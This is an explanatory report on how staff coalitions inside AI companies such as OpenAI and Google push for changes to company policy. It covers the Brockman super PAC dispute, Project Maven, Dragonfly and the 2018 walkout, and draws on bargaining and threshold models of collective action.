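# How staff coalitions inside AI companies change company policy

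## What AI companies decide for themselves, and who inside has a say

AI companies set many of their own rules. They choose which governments to sell to, how much testing a new model needs before release, what employees may say in public and which political causes to fund. Employees who object to one of these choices sometimes work together to change it.

A dispute at OpenAI is a recent example. In 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give directly to candidates). It campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or limits on new data centres, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. Some OpenAI employees disliked the connection. On 1 June 2026 Jason Kwon,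 the chief strategy officer, previewed a public statement for staff, according to Lovely (2026) in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. In the published version, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for the company. Four months later Brockman told staff that he did not plan to give a second $25 million and called the affair "so much of a distraction", as Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

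It is less clear how much the employees caused that retreat. Lovely credits them in the headline, but Yildirim writes of an "intense backlash", which may include critics who never worked at OpenAI. The money was also Brockman's own, so OpenAI had no formal decision to reverse and instead changed its public position.

Company self-governance means that a company sets and enforces rules on its own conduct that the law doesn't require. A company policy is one of these rules or standing decisions, such as a limit in a contract, a condition for release, or a rule on staff speech. An internal coalition is a group of people inside a company, often from different teams and ranks, who act together to change one of its decisions or rules. An engineer who resigns alone in protest is not a coalition, though the resignation may help one form. Most of the cases below come from frontier AI companies, which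 train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

AI companies set many of their own rules partly because governments have reasons to leave them alone. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that states hoping to gain power from their large corporations will often rely on them rather than restrain them. Reis concludes that regulation needs help from the researchers and engineers who build the systems. The position paper cites several occasions when these employees tried to use their influence, but it does not measure how much they have.

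### Which rules staff have tried to change

Tech workers have long protested their companies' contracts with armies, police forces and immigration authorities. In 2018 Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google and Amazon workers later published an anonymous letter against a contract with Israel because they feared the technology would harm Palestinians. Reis describes both cases. In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that Liguori objected to existing contracts rather than a future AI catastrophe.

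Some employees who oppose military work ask the company to set red lines, meaning uses it says in advance it will not permit, rather than refuse the work altogether. A government customer may prefer "any lawful use" terms, which let it use the system for anything the law allows. Much of the argument over military AI is about which of these goes into the contract.

Safety is the other large area. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do if it finds them. Staff can press for stricter tests, or argue that a particular model is not ready for release. The pace of development is a related but wider matter, which includes how soon to train the next model and how much computing power and staff time to devote to making it safe. Jan Leike touched on all of these matters on leaving OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had taken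 a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Leike had co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under control even if they became more capable than people.

Rules on speech matter for every other campaign, because employees who cannot criticise the company have trouble finding allies. In 2024, OpenAI's use of non-disparagement clauses, which forbid current or former employees to criticise the company, became a public controversy. In the same weeks, a group of AI company employees published an open letter, known as "Right to Warn", asking for a way to act when a laboratory endangers safety. *OpenAI #8*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, covers both stories together.

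Political spending is the newest of these subjects, and the one where it is least clear what counts as company policy. In its June statement, OpenAI said that employees who donate to political groups "speak for themselves and not OpenAI" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*). That is harder to accept about the company's president than about a junior engineer. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* also objected that the statement left out the role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, in setting up the super PAC. So OpenAI's staff and critics were partly disputing whether the matter was company business at all.

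### How a company reaches a decision

Companies seldom publish exactly how they make decisions, and the process differs between firms. A sale to a defence ministry is a reasonably typical example. A sales team finds the customer and works with engineers to draft a description of what the system would do. Lawyers check the draft for legal risk. Policy staff, who deal with governments and maintain the company's published principles, consider whether the sale fits those principles and how outsiders will react. If these groups disagree, a senior executive decides, and a large or contentious deal goes to the chief executive. The board of directors usually sees only the most important matters, though in most companies it can dismiss the chief executive. A safety framework goes through a similar process, but it starts with researchers, who draft the tests, and product staff then comment on them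 with a launch date in mind.

Employees without formal power can influence the decision at most of these points. Whoever writes the technical description or runs the tests has some control over which problems the lawyers and executives see. During the review, anyone can send objections to the policy team, ask an awkward question at a company meeting, or look for a senior sponsor, meaning an executive or hard-to-replace expert who will take the demand to the decision-makers. Once the company has signed, employees have to take more drastic steps, such as refusing to work on the project, protesting in public or leaving. They are also asking for much more by then, because the company would lose money and a customer by cancelling a signed contract, but little by changing a draft clause.

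Alex Turner, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, tried several of these routes in 2026. According to Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the effort to stop a Pentagon deal began with an attempt to make signing cause trouble for Google inside the company. Turner then appealed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, having spoken to Dean earlier about concerns over Google's part in immigration enforcement. Later, Turner messaged the chief executive directly and put forward a written framework for such contracts, which was not evaluated. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give way, but it then "quietly" signed. This is the account of one unhappy participant, but it shows how a person can reach people near the top and still have no part in the decision.

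Employees also have to know that a decision is coming. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* relays former OpenAI engineer Calvin French-Owen's description of a company that changed direction quickly and ran on Slack, the workplace messaging service. Some Slack areas needed special permission, and the company guarded its revenue figures closely. French-Owen also said that OpenAI paid close attention to X, so a post that spread widely there had a good chance of reaching the people in charge. If he is right, employees may sometimes get leaders' attention faster by posting publicly than by raising an issue internally.

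### Bargaining, leaving and getting heard

Organisation theorists were writing about this kind of conflict long before AI companies existed. Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), rejected the habit of treating a company as a single person with a single aim. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not," they wrote. On their view the whole firm is a coalition of managers, workers, investors and others who want different things, and its goals are whatever these people have bargained their way to so far. (Their "coalition" is the entire company. An internal coalition, as defined above, is a smaller group that bargains within it.)

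A firm's members cooperate in return for what Cyert and March called side payments, which include money, authority and promises about policy. The economist Robert Gibbons (2019) explains in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* that promises about policy matter because a company cannot write an enforceable contract with its staff over every future decision, so it often wins their support by committing itself to a direction. He gives the example of a business school dean who gathers a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organisations over finance and accounting. A company that promises to put safety first does the same with researchers it wants to hire. In both cases, the organisation can withdraw the promise in the next round of bargaining, when other members have more to offer.

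Gibbons's essay also notes that Cyert and March expected each part of a firm to slant the information it passes upward, and the people at the top to discount it accordingly. Executives know that a safety team wants more caution, so they may give its warnings less weight than they should. Gibbons also describes a 2015 model by the economist Michael Powell. When a few people hold control, everyone else has a strong reason to lobby them, so the firm may limit the flow of information to reduce lobbying. Restricted Slack channels have ordinary explanations, such as fear of leaks to the press, but they would also reduce lobbying.

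The theory explains why a chief executive might respond to people who have no vote. Gibbons quotes Chester Barnard, who argued in 1938 that good executives do not issue orders that "cannot or will not be obeyed". But none of this proves that employees win. Cyert and March offered it as an "impression" that most managers spend more effort on managing their own coalition than on the outside world, and Gibbons concedes that economists have barely begun to build formal models of the idea, let alone test them.

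In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in order to change it, which he called voice. Exit is simple, and a person can do it alone. Voice takes time and may bring punishment, and someone acting alone often stands to lose more than they could hope to gain. It usually works only when several people speak together, which raises the problem of who goes first and how many must join before the rest will follow.

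Exit and voice also affect each other. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave. But Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, which deprives the organisation of its best critics. Leike's resignation from OpenAI fits both points. It drew attention to his criticism, but it also left the company with one fewer senior researcher to make the same case in meetings.

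Hirschman wrote less about how a complaint reaches the people who can act on it. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford took up that problem in 1993. They used the term "issue selling" for the ways people below the top of an organisation get those above them to notice an issue and see it in a particular way. In their view, no issue is important in itself, so someone has to make the case for it to top managers, who can attend to only a few issues at a time.

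The evidence comes from interviews with managers. *Moves that matter* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 2001) examined 82 accounts of attempts to sell an issue. The managers attributed success to how a person packaged the issue, whom that person involved and when. *Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997) examined how middle managers decide whether to speak up. The signs of a good moment they named most often were top managers who were willing to listen and a supportive culture.

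These findings may not fully apply to AI companies. The 82 accounts came from 42 mid-level managers at a single nonprofit hospital, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*, and an "issue" meant anything that might affect the hospital's performance. Those managers were mostly offering their superiors something useful, whereas an engineer who wants to stop a military contract is asking superiors to give up revenue. The natural way to make such a demand is to argue that the contract endangers the company, for example by hurting its reputation or its ability to hire. This may get a hearing where a moral objection would not, but the argument fails if the danger fades or a manager finds a cheaper way to deal with it.

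### Why AI companies are an unusual setting

Most employees who dislike a corporate policy can do little about it, but AI researchers have some advantages. One is that their employers have made large promises in writing. OpenAI (2026), in a policy agenda of 3 June, restated its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across the board, benefits all of humanity. The first principle on its list is to resist the concentration of power in the hands of a few. Employees can compare a contract or a donation with these promises, and many of them joined because of such promises. When OpenAI's staff revolted over the board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the management professor Tammy Madsen told Fortune (2023) that the employees' commitment to one another and to the mission was "refreshing". But people can disagree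 about what such broad promises require. After Google signed its Pentagon deal, according to Turner, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, insisted that the company's AI principles "haven't changed".

Shareholdings are a more mixed advantage. AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares, which can be worth far more than the salary at a fast-growing company. Researchers who have already sold some can afford to quit, but those who haven't could lose a lot of money if they leave early or if a campaign drives away a large customer. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement clause also risked losing equity they had already earned.

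Reis cites the researcher Haydn Belfield, who traced the successes of AI worker activism to a shared culture and to the bargaining power workers have when talent is scarce and in high demand. The events of November 2023 showed that power. Even after Altman returned, experts warned that OpenAI might lose many of its best people, as Hetzner (2023) reported in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*. A company can replace a lost customer more easily than a team that knows how to train its next model. But researchers with this bargaining power don't always use it. By 2025, Reis saw some evidence that large AI companies were taking on more military work and meeting less resistance from their own staff.

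## How a coalition forms and what gives it bargaining power

A coalition usually starts with one employee who thinks something is wrong and doesn't know how many colleagues agree. That person has to name the problem, find others who share the worry, put the demand in terms the company already accepts, and get commitments from people who will act. The group then needs a senior sponsor and a specific proposal, which it has to present before the company decides. Real campaigns skip steps or take them out of order.

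Researchers have hardly studied how staff coalitions form and gain bargaining power inside frontier AI companies. Reis (2026, *Design Concept*) describes tech workers at companies with geopolitical influence as a group that researchers seldom engage. The closest evidence comes from three interview studies of people who raised ethical concerns elsewhere in the technology industry.

The most recent study, *RAI Advocacy* (Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2025), draws on interviews with 22 advocates of responsible AI, the usual corporate name for work on making AI systems fair, safe and accountable. Sixteen worked at one large technology company, which also employed two of the researchers. Only eight had this work in their job descriptions. The researchers identified five challenges in the interviews and fourteen ways of responding to them.

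| What stood in the way | How advocates responded |
|---|---|
| Colleagues knew little about responsible AI | Spoke up when the subject arose; used alarming real examples; built an audience and adapted to it |
| Colleagues didn't see how it applied to their case | Showed its business value; pointed to existing policies; appealed to beliefs colleagues already held, for instance about privacy |
| Product teams saw advocates as opponents | Took the tone of a partner; stressed shared goals; avoided the phrase "responsible AI"; talked through how a risk might unfold |
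| Nobody was sure whether a product had a problem | Brought in people with different expertise; wrote short, concrete documents |
| Nobody was sure what to do about it | Accepted small gains; drew on personal networks |

The other two studies are older. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on a survey of 115 people who build software, conducted between May and August 2022, and interviews with 21 of them. Anyone with an ethical concern could volunteer, so the results can't show how common such concerns are. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at industry talks and webinars in 2022. The researchers approached more than 150 people, but many refused, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

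All three studies rely on people's accounts of their own efforts, most of which aimed to improve a product rather than stop a sale. Duran and colleagues also warn that they conducted their interviews when American politics was more favorable to responsible AI.

### From a private worry to a shared demand

Unease about the work is common. In a 2024 survey of 421 developers, more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Most also admitted they would turn a blind eye if their job put them in a compromising position. A coalition therefore seldom lacks potential sympathisers, but few of them have told anyone how they feel.

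Whether a company fixes a problem depends partly on how the first person to raise it describes it. Widder and colleagues sorted concerns by how much of the business they called into question, from bugs to objections to the company's whole reason for existing. An engineer who reported a fault in a crane-safety simulation got a prompt investigation, because everyone involved wanted the simulation to be right. A worker at a payday lender saw no point in complaining, since "you're actually asking to shut down the business." Military uses were the most common concern in the survey, raised by 17 people. An objection to a military contract can fall almost anywhere on this range, depending on whether the objector wants a limit written into the contract or wants the company out of defence.

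The next step is to find out who agrees, which is awkward when the subject is moral. People avoid telling colleagues, especially senior ones, that they are doing something wrong. One of Widder's interviewees, the only person in the office with an ethical concern, felt "kind of like an outcast". Another searched the staff directory and the company intranet for people with similar interests and started reading and discussion groups. An employee whom Ali and colleagues call Dave asked around to learn who had the most influence on each team.

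A reorganisation can break connections like these in a day, even though they take months to build. Technology companies reorganise often for ordinary reasons, so this can happen without any manager intending to harm a coalition. One intern told Ali and colleagues of having three bosses in three months.

Once a few people agree, they have to decide how to present their demand. The interviewees consistently avoided the language of ethics. Kate, another of Ali's interviewees, very rarely said "fairness" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Duran's advocates compared responsible AI with security and privacy, which their colleagues already took seriously. A machine-learning researcher in Widder's study worried that a system for identifying faces would be used for surveillance. He told managers that the team was too short-staffed to build it, and they agreed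 to his suggestion of an easier project, checking whether two photographs show the same person.

That researcher got what he wanted, but his argument would work only as long as the staff shortage lasted. Framing can also narrow what staff can ask for. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) point to research suggesting that a company's responsible-AI standards, which appear to give worried employees official backing, may also limit which worries count as legitimate. And staff who argue from the company's interest can expect to be asked for proof. The intern with three bosses also told Ali and colleagues that his job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing its product down to prevent it, but he never saw evidence that strong.

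### Commitments, a sponsor and a deadline

Colleagues who share a concern have not necessarily agreed to act on it, so organisers need to know who will speak at a meeting, sign a letter, refuse an assignment or leave. One of Widder's interviewees thought that the force of one person's ultimatum depends on how important that person is, but that managers who expect to lose "a big chunk of employees" may decide the loss would be too damaging. Hardly anyone in the study had tried to act as a group, and the only interviewee who brought up unions had done some organising alone.

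The coalition also needs someone senior to speak for it. Morgan, a former ethics worker in Ali's study, said that sometimes no vice-president would speak for a team that was getting in the way of a product launch, because they had nothing to gain by it. Some organisers consider senior support more important than numbers. At Google, Alex Turner put much of his effort into asking senior people, especially Jeff Dean, to use their influence. One of Duran's advocates approached executives indirectly, by finding out who normally brought a particular executive customer feedback and having that person present the concern.

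A sponsor needs something concrete to present. Another advocate told Duran and colleagues that people who wanted to help couldn't take a message further without "a tangible thing", such as a single page or a short slide deck, setting out the problem and the proposed remedy. A third described showing executives a table of fifty rows, each marking a task on which the company was still at the most basic stage. When the executives asked for improvement, the advocate had a timetable and a staffing estimate ready.

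Timing matters as much as the document. Ali's interviewees had their best experiences when product teams consulted them at the design stage. Often the teams came much later, when the model was already trained and the launch was near, and told the ethics staff there wasn't time. A coalition that wants to change a contract or a release faces the same difficulty, and a contract is also harder to change once it is signed.

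### When management gives way

Sometimes a good case is enough, particularly if executives hadn't known about the problem. When they do know and still disagree, the coalition has to bargain. A simple condition describes when it should succeed:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the staff will carry out their threat, *L* is what the company would lose if they did, and *C* is what it would lose by conceding. Managers estimate all three, so a group that is prepared to resign has no bargaining power if managers think it is bluffing.

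*L* includes the expense of hiring replacements, and may also include a delayed model, lost customers and recruits who go elsewhere. When most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in November 2023, *L* was close to the value of the whole company. *C* includes lost revenue, an annoyed customer and the encouragement that a concession gives to the next group with a demand. Staff can also threaten action short of resignation, and the threat can be unspoken. A slowdown might cost the company less than a walkout but still have more effect if managers think it much more likely.

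In an example with invented numbers, forty engineers tell a company that they will resign unless it adds a ban on domestic surveillance to a draft government contract. Managers believe that losing all forty would cost $200 million, mostly by delaying the next model, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of this happening. The expected loss from refusing is therefore $20 million. The managers expect the ban to cost $50 million, because the customer would pay less or might not sign, so they refuse.

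The engineers could make the threat more believable. If they all sign dated resignation letters and managers raise their estimate to 30 per cent, the company's expected loss from the threat rises to $60 million and it should concede. Or the engineers could ask for less. If a narrower clause would cost the company only $15 million, the original threat, at 10 per cent, is already enough. Employees who think about bargaining power tend to focus on the first option, but the second may be easier, which is one reason the exact wording of a demand matters so much.

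Management can also change the numbers. Suppose it spends $5 million on bonuses for the ten engineers it most needs to keep, and they stay. If losing the other thirty would cost $60 million, a 30 per cent chance of losing them is an expected cost of $18 million. Adding the bonuses brings the total to $23 million, less than half the cost of conceding. The condition must therefore also require that conceding cost less than buying off, replacing or outlasting the people who object.

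In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google, partly over fears about what Google would do with their technology, as Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (2026) from reporting in the *New York Times*. Google raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. This fits the bargaining account, but it doesn't prove that they stayed because of the money.

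The two sides of the condition come from research on social movements. In *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change* (2010), Joseph Luders argued that anyone facing a movement's demands compares the harm they would suffer from disruption with the harm they would suffer from conceding. They give in when disruption would hurt them a lot and conceding would hurt little, and they resist when the reverse is true. If both would hurt a lot, they waver between offering token concessions and punishing people. King (2011) expected disruption to work especially well against corporations, because a few senior managers make the decisions there.

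But people don't always act on this calculation. In *Vacillators or Resisters?*, Erin-Beth Turner and Gianluca De Fazio tested Luders's account on the Northern Irish government's response to the civil rights movement of 1968. William Craig, the minister of home affairs, stood to lose a lot whether he conceded or resisted, so by Luders's account he should have wavered. He resisted throughout, lost his post and went on opposing the movement for years. They concluded that the account should also include ideology and emotion. In a company, an executive who believes that arming a democracy is a duty may refuse a staff demand under pressure that would make an indifferent colleague give way, and one who privately agrees with the staff may give way sooner.

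The quantities also change over time. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that Google employees had less leverage over that year's Pentagon deal than staff once had over Project Maven. Either a fall in *L* or a rise in *C* would explain this, and outsiders can't easily tell which occurred. Lovely expects *L* to fall because AI researchers are trying to build systems that can do AI research, and a company with such systems could replace its researchers with computer chips.

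### How one missing person can stop the rest

The bargaining condition assumes that a coalition already exists. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), explains how one forms or fails to form. Joining becomes safer as more people join, so each person has a participation threshold, the number of others who must already have joined before that person will. For example, someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, while someone with a threshold of 5 waits until five others have joined.

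Granovetter's example was a crowd of a hundred people close to rioting, but the same reasoning applies to ten employees considering an open letter. Suppose each employee will sign once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one person at each number. The person at 0 signs first, which is enough for the person at 1 to sign. Those two signatures are enough for the person at 2, and so on until all ten have signed.

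The outcome changes if the person whose threshold was 1 takes out a mortgage and now wants to see two signatures first, even if the other nine employees' opinions stay the same. The person at 0 still signs, but nobody else is willing to be second, so the letter ends with one name on it.

Granovetter warned against inferring what a group's members want from how the group behaves, because two nearly identical groups can behave in opposite ways. An executive looking at the second letter could easily make this mistake and conclude that one eccentric employee had a grievance and the rest of the staff were content. Knowing the average threshold doesn't reliably predict the outcome either. In another of Granovetter's examples, a hundred people have thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people act if the spread of the curve is just below a critical value, and nearly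 everyone acts if it is just above.

A single retention bonus or dismissal can break a coalition when each employee waits for a certain number of colleagues to join first. A bonus that an employee would lose by leaving raises the number that employee waits for, and if nobody else is ready to join at that point, everyone who would have joined later stays out too. Dismissal removes a person altogether, and it may also frighten the others into waiting for more colleagues to join. Lovely notes that Google fired about 50 employees in 2024 who had protested against its contract with the Israeli government. The employees who remained saw that joining early could get them fired.

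The first example depends on an unbroken sequence of thresholds, which no real office has. In *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, Fontanari (2026) calculated what happens when one person starts and everyone else's threshold is random. In a group of ten, if each of the other nine thresholds is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, the formula gives a 39 per cent chance that nobody follows and a 10 per cent chance that all ten join. In very large groups, one person can start a mass movement only if enough people will join after seeing very few others do so.

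Friendships also affect who joins. Granovetter imagined a person who will join once half of a crowd of 100 has joined, when only 48 have. If 15 of that person's 20 friends are among the 48, and friends count double, the share appears to be 52.5 per cent and the person joins. It therefore helps to ask people individually, through someone they trust. But friendships can also interrupt a chain. When Granovetter's team added friendships to a simulated crowd of 100 in which each person who joined would otherwise have prompted the next, the most common result in most versions was a single participant.

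In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) returned to the model and found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior changes the classic result. In the letter example, one of the ten could sign on impulse, a little before it feels safe, which would close the gap and lead the others to sign. Nobody has measured the thresholds of staff at an AI company, so the model can explain why small events might have large effects but can't forecast any particular campaign.

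### What makes people hesitate

A person's threshold depends on what they stand to lose. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait longer than tenured teachers before joining a strike, and the engineers in Widder's study described similar calculations. Those with savings and no dependants found it easier to act. One could afford to leave only because of his late father's life insurance. Immigrants whose visas depended on their jobs were in a much weaker position, because in the United States a holder of the common H-1B visa has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor.

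Workplace culture has less predictable effects. Some respondents said easy access to executives helped them speak up, while others found it harder to object because the boss was friendly. One interviewee thought remote work had made him bolder, since he had fewer social ties to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion.

Raising a concern is also exhausting, and the studies agree on this more than on almost anything else. One engineer told Widder and colleagues about vomiting in the car park before work because of what the job required. Another was seriously depressed and spent weeks in bed after he escalated a concern without success. Many of the advocates in Duran's study did this work in addition to their ordinary jobs and took each rejection personally. Ali's interviewees thought the risk fell most heavily on women and people from minorities, who were often the most invested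 in the work.

The strain affects who stays in a coalition and whom it reaches. One of Duran's advocates at first talked to everyone, including people who didn't care, but found it so draining that he or she now dealt mainly with people who already cared. That is a sensible way to avoid burnout, but it means the coalition stops recruiting among the undecided, who would have to be its later members.

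### Pledges that take effect only together

Coalitions are hard to form partly because the first few people to join publicly are exposed until more join. A conditional pledge removes that problem. Each person signs privately, and the organisers release the names only once enough people have signed.

For the ten employees, the table compares open signing with a pledge that takes effect for the largest group in which everyone's threshold is met. The numbers are invented.

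| Thresholds in the group | Sign openly | Sign by conditional pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 (one person grows cautious) | 1 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 (the company dismisses that person) | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 (nobody needs more than five others) | 1 | 9 |

In the second row, the pledge lets the letter go ahead. All ten people are willing to sign alongside nine others, so the gap near the start no longer matters. In the third row, the pledge fails because the most cautious person wanted nine companions and only eight are left. Without that signature, the next most cautious person drops out, and so on down to the person who would have signed alone. A pledge works best when the group could lose several members and still go ahead, as in the last row. Organisers would therefore do well to set the required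 number comfortably below the number of people they expect to sign.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the internet forum LessWrong in May 2026, would apply the idea to the whole industry. Researchers would promise to stop advancing AI models for a set number of months if enough employees at every frontier company made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out or come to work and do only safety research. The length of the pause and the number of signers required would be set after a survey of what researchers would accept. A website would show how many had signed at each company, with the companies' names hidden, so that signers could see when the pause was getting close and prepare for it.

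The proposal's author could not run the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to. Organisers would have to check that signers work where they say they do, but the author saw no risk-free way to verify a work email address. A leaked list would expose the people the scheme is meant to protect. The proposal also requires signatures at every company, so staff at a single company could block everyone else by not signing. The proposed list includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose researchers may face government scrutiny as well as the loss of their jobs. Leaving companies out could undermine the pause, however. One reader replied that the laboratories behind the leaders were only two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need their staff too.

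Terms that make a pledge easier to sign can also make it less threatening to management. The proposal would let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, which should attract more signatures. But managers who know this will estimate a lower *p*, and may wait to see how many signers remain when the pledge falls due.

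## Petitions and walkouts

In a petition, staff write down a demand, collect signatures and send them to someone who can grant the demand. Signing a petition commits people to much less than pledging to stop work. A petition doesn't harm the company by itself, so it works only if it changes what managers, colleagues or outsiders do.

A petition gives managers a rough count of the employees who object. Who signs also matters, because if many senior engineers do, the company would probably struggle to replace those who left. But signing takes little effort, and managers can't tell which signers would resign and which would complain but stay. Employees who share the objection learn that they are not alone, which matters to anyone waiting for others to join first. Journalists can put the number of signers in a headline, and customers and potential recruits may read the story.

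A walkout can do all of this too, and because it is a short strike, it also shows that employees will stop work together for the cause, even if only for half an hour.

Google staff have the longest record of petitions and walkouts. They have petitioned repeatedly over military and government work since 2018, and their first big petition was their most successful.

### Project Maven

Google signed its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, in September 2017. Many employees knew nothing about it until late February 2018, when word began to spread inside the company, according to Gizmodo (2018), which broke the story in March. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the project at a staff meeting soon afterwards. A spokesperson said Google was already drafting "policies and safeguards" for its use of machine learning.

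Employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that Google cancel Maven and "draft, publicize, and enforce" a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (Fortune, 2018). By 4 April more than 3,100 people had signed the letter, including dozens of senior engineers, as Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in the *New York Times*. Google called the work "non-offensive". A company spokesman said that most people had signed before Google had a chance to explain the project (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *'The business of war'*). But the number of signatures kept rising, to nearly 4,000 by mid-May, which suggests that a lack of explanation was not the main problem.

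By then Greene had hosted several sessions at which speakers argued for and against Maven. About a dozen employees were resigning anyway, in what Gizmodo called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Many wrote down their reasons, which staff collected in an internal document. Some objected to any military work. Others said that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in hearing objections. Google's defense was that it was only supplying open-source software that the military could use without its help. Gizmodo's reporters thought at the time that the pressure had done little to sway the company.

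Less than three weeks later, on 1 June, Greene told cloud staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". The letter had more than 4,000 signatures by then, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

The evidence of why Google gave way is unusually direct. Three people told Gizmodo that Greene had called the backlash terrible for the company and said Google had chosen Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces Gizmodo's account. Her word "backlash" covers both staff anger and bad press, but much of the bad press was about the staff anger.

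On 7 June Google published its AI Principles, which included a list of uses it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google could proceed despite a material risk if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone do so
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
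- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

In the same document, Google promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In a note to customers that day, *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) said Google would forgo certain government contracts but would still do everything it could for the military within the new rules.

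The employees won a lot, but less than they had asked for. Google let the contract run to its end instead of canceling it at once, and it adopted a ban on weapons rather than on all warfare technology. Google had always maintained that Maven was non-offensive, so by its own account, the new rule might not have excluded the project that provoked it.

The campaign also probably affected the content of Google's principles more than the decision to write them. The company had talked about drafting a policy before the letter became public, though staff were still waiting to see it in May. The Pentagon kept its drone programme. The data company Palantir took over the work, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

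In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth billions of dollars. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) lists the withdrawal, alongside Maven, among the things AI workers had achieved by organising.

### Dragonfly and the 2018 walkout

In August 2018, two months after the principles appeared, the public learned that Google had been secretly building Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Employees circulated another open letter. In an anonymous accompanying email, two of them complained that staff organising against each new project "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions" and called the practice "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" (quoted in Belfield).

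Petitions are limited because employees can oppose only the projects they hear about and have to collect names again each time. In July 2019 a Google executive, Karan Bhatia, told a US Senate hearing that the company had ended Dragonfly. Politicians had attacked the project too, and almost a year had passed since the employees' letter, so it is hard to say how much the staff contributed.

The walkout on 1 November 2018 was about how Google treated its own workers. A week earlier the *New York Times* had reported that Google gave Andy Rubin, a senior executive, a $90 million exit package after asking him to resign over an allegation of sexual misconduct. Seven core organisers put together the protest in less than three days. More than 20,000 employees and contractors around the world took part, and they made five demands.

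| What the organisers asked for | What Google did |
|---|---|
| An end to forced arbitration, which sends workers' disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court | Ended it for employees, for all types of claim, in February 2019 |
| A public report on sexual harassment at the company | Produced an internal report |
| A better process for reporting misconduct | Promised improvements |
| A commitment to end unequal pay | Restated existing diversity commitments |
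| A chief diversity officer who answers to the chief executive, and an employee representative | Did not agree to either |

Google met the first demand most fully. Belfield judges that the walkout contributed to that change. It covered full-time workers, although contractors had walked out too. Google did not meet the demand to give staff a formal say in how the company was run. Without that say, staff would have to protest again whenever they wanted something else.

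Organising became harder as experienced people left. By July 2019, four of the seven core organisers had gone, and two of the seven said that Google had retaliated against them. In August 2019, another group petitioned the company not to bid for a contract with US Customs and Border Protection and to refuse work for two other immigration agencies. Fortune (2019) reported that the petition had 70 signatures when the group announced it.

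### What became of the AI Principles

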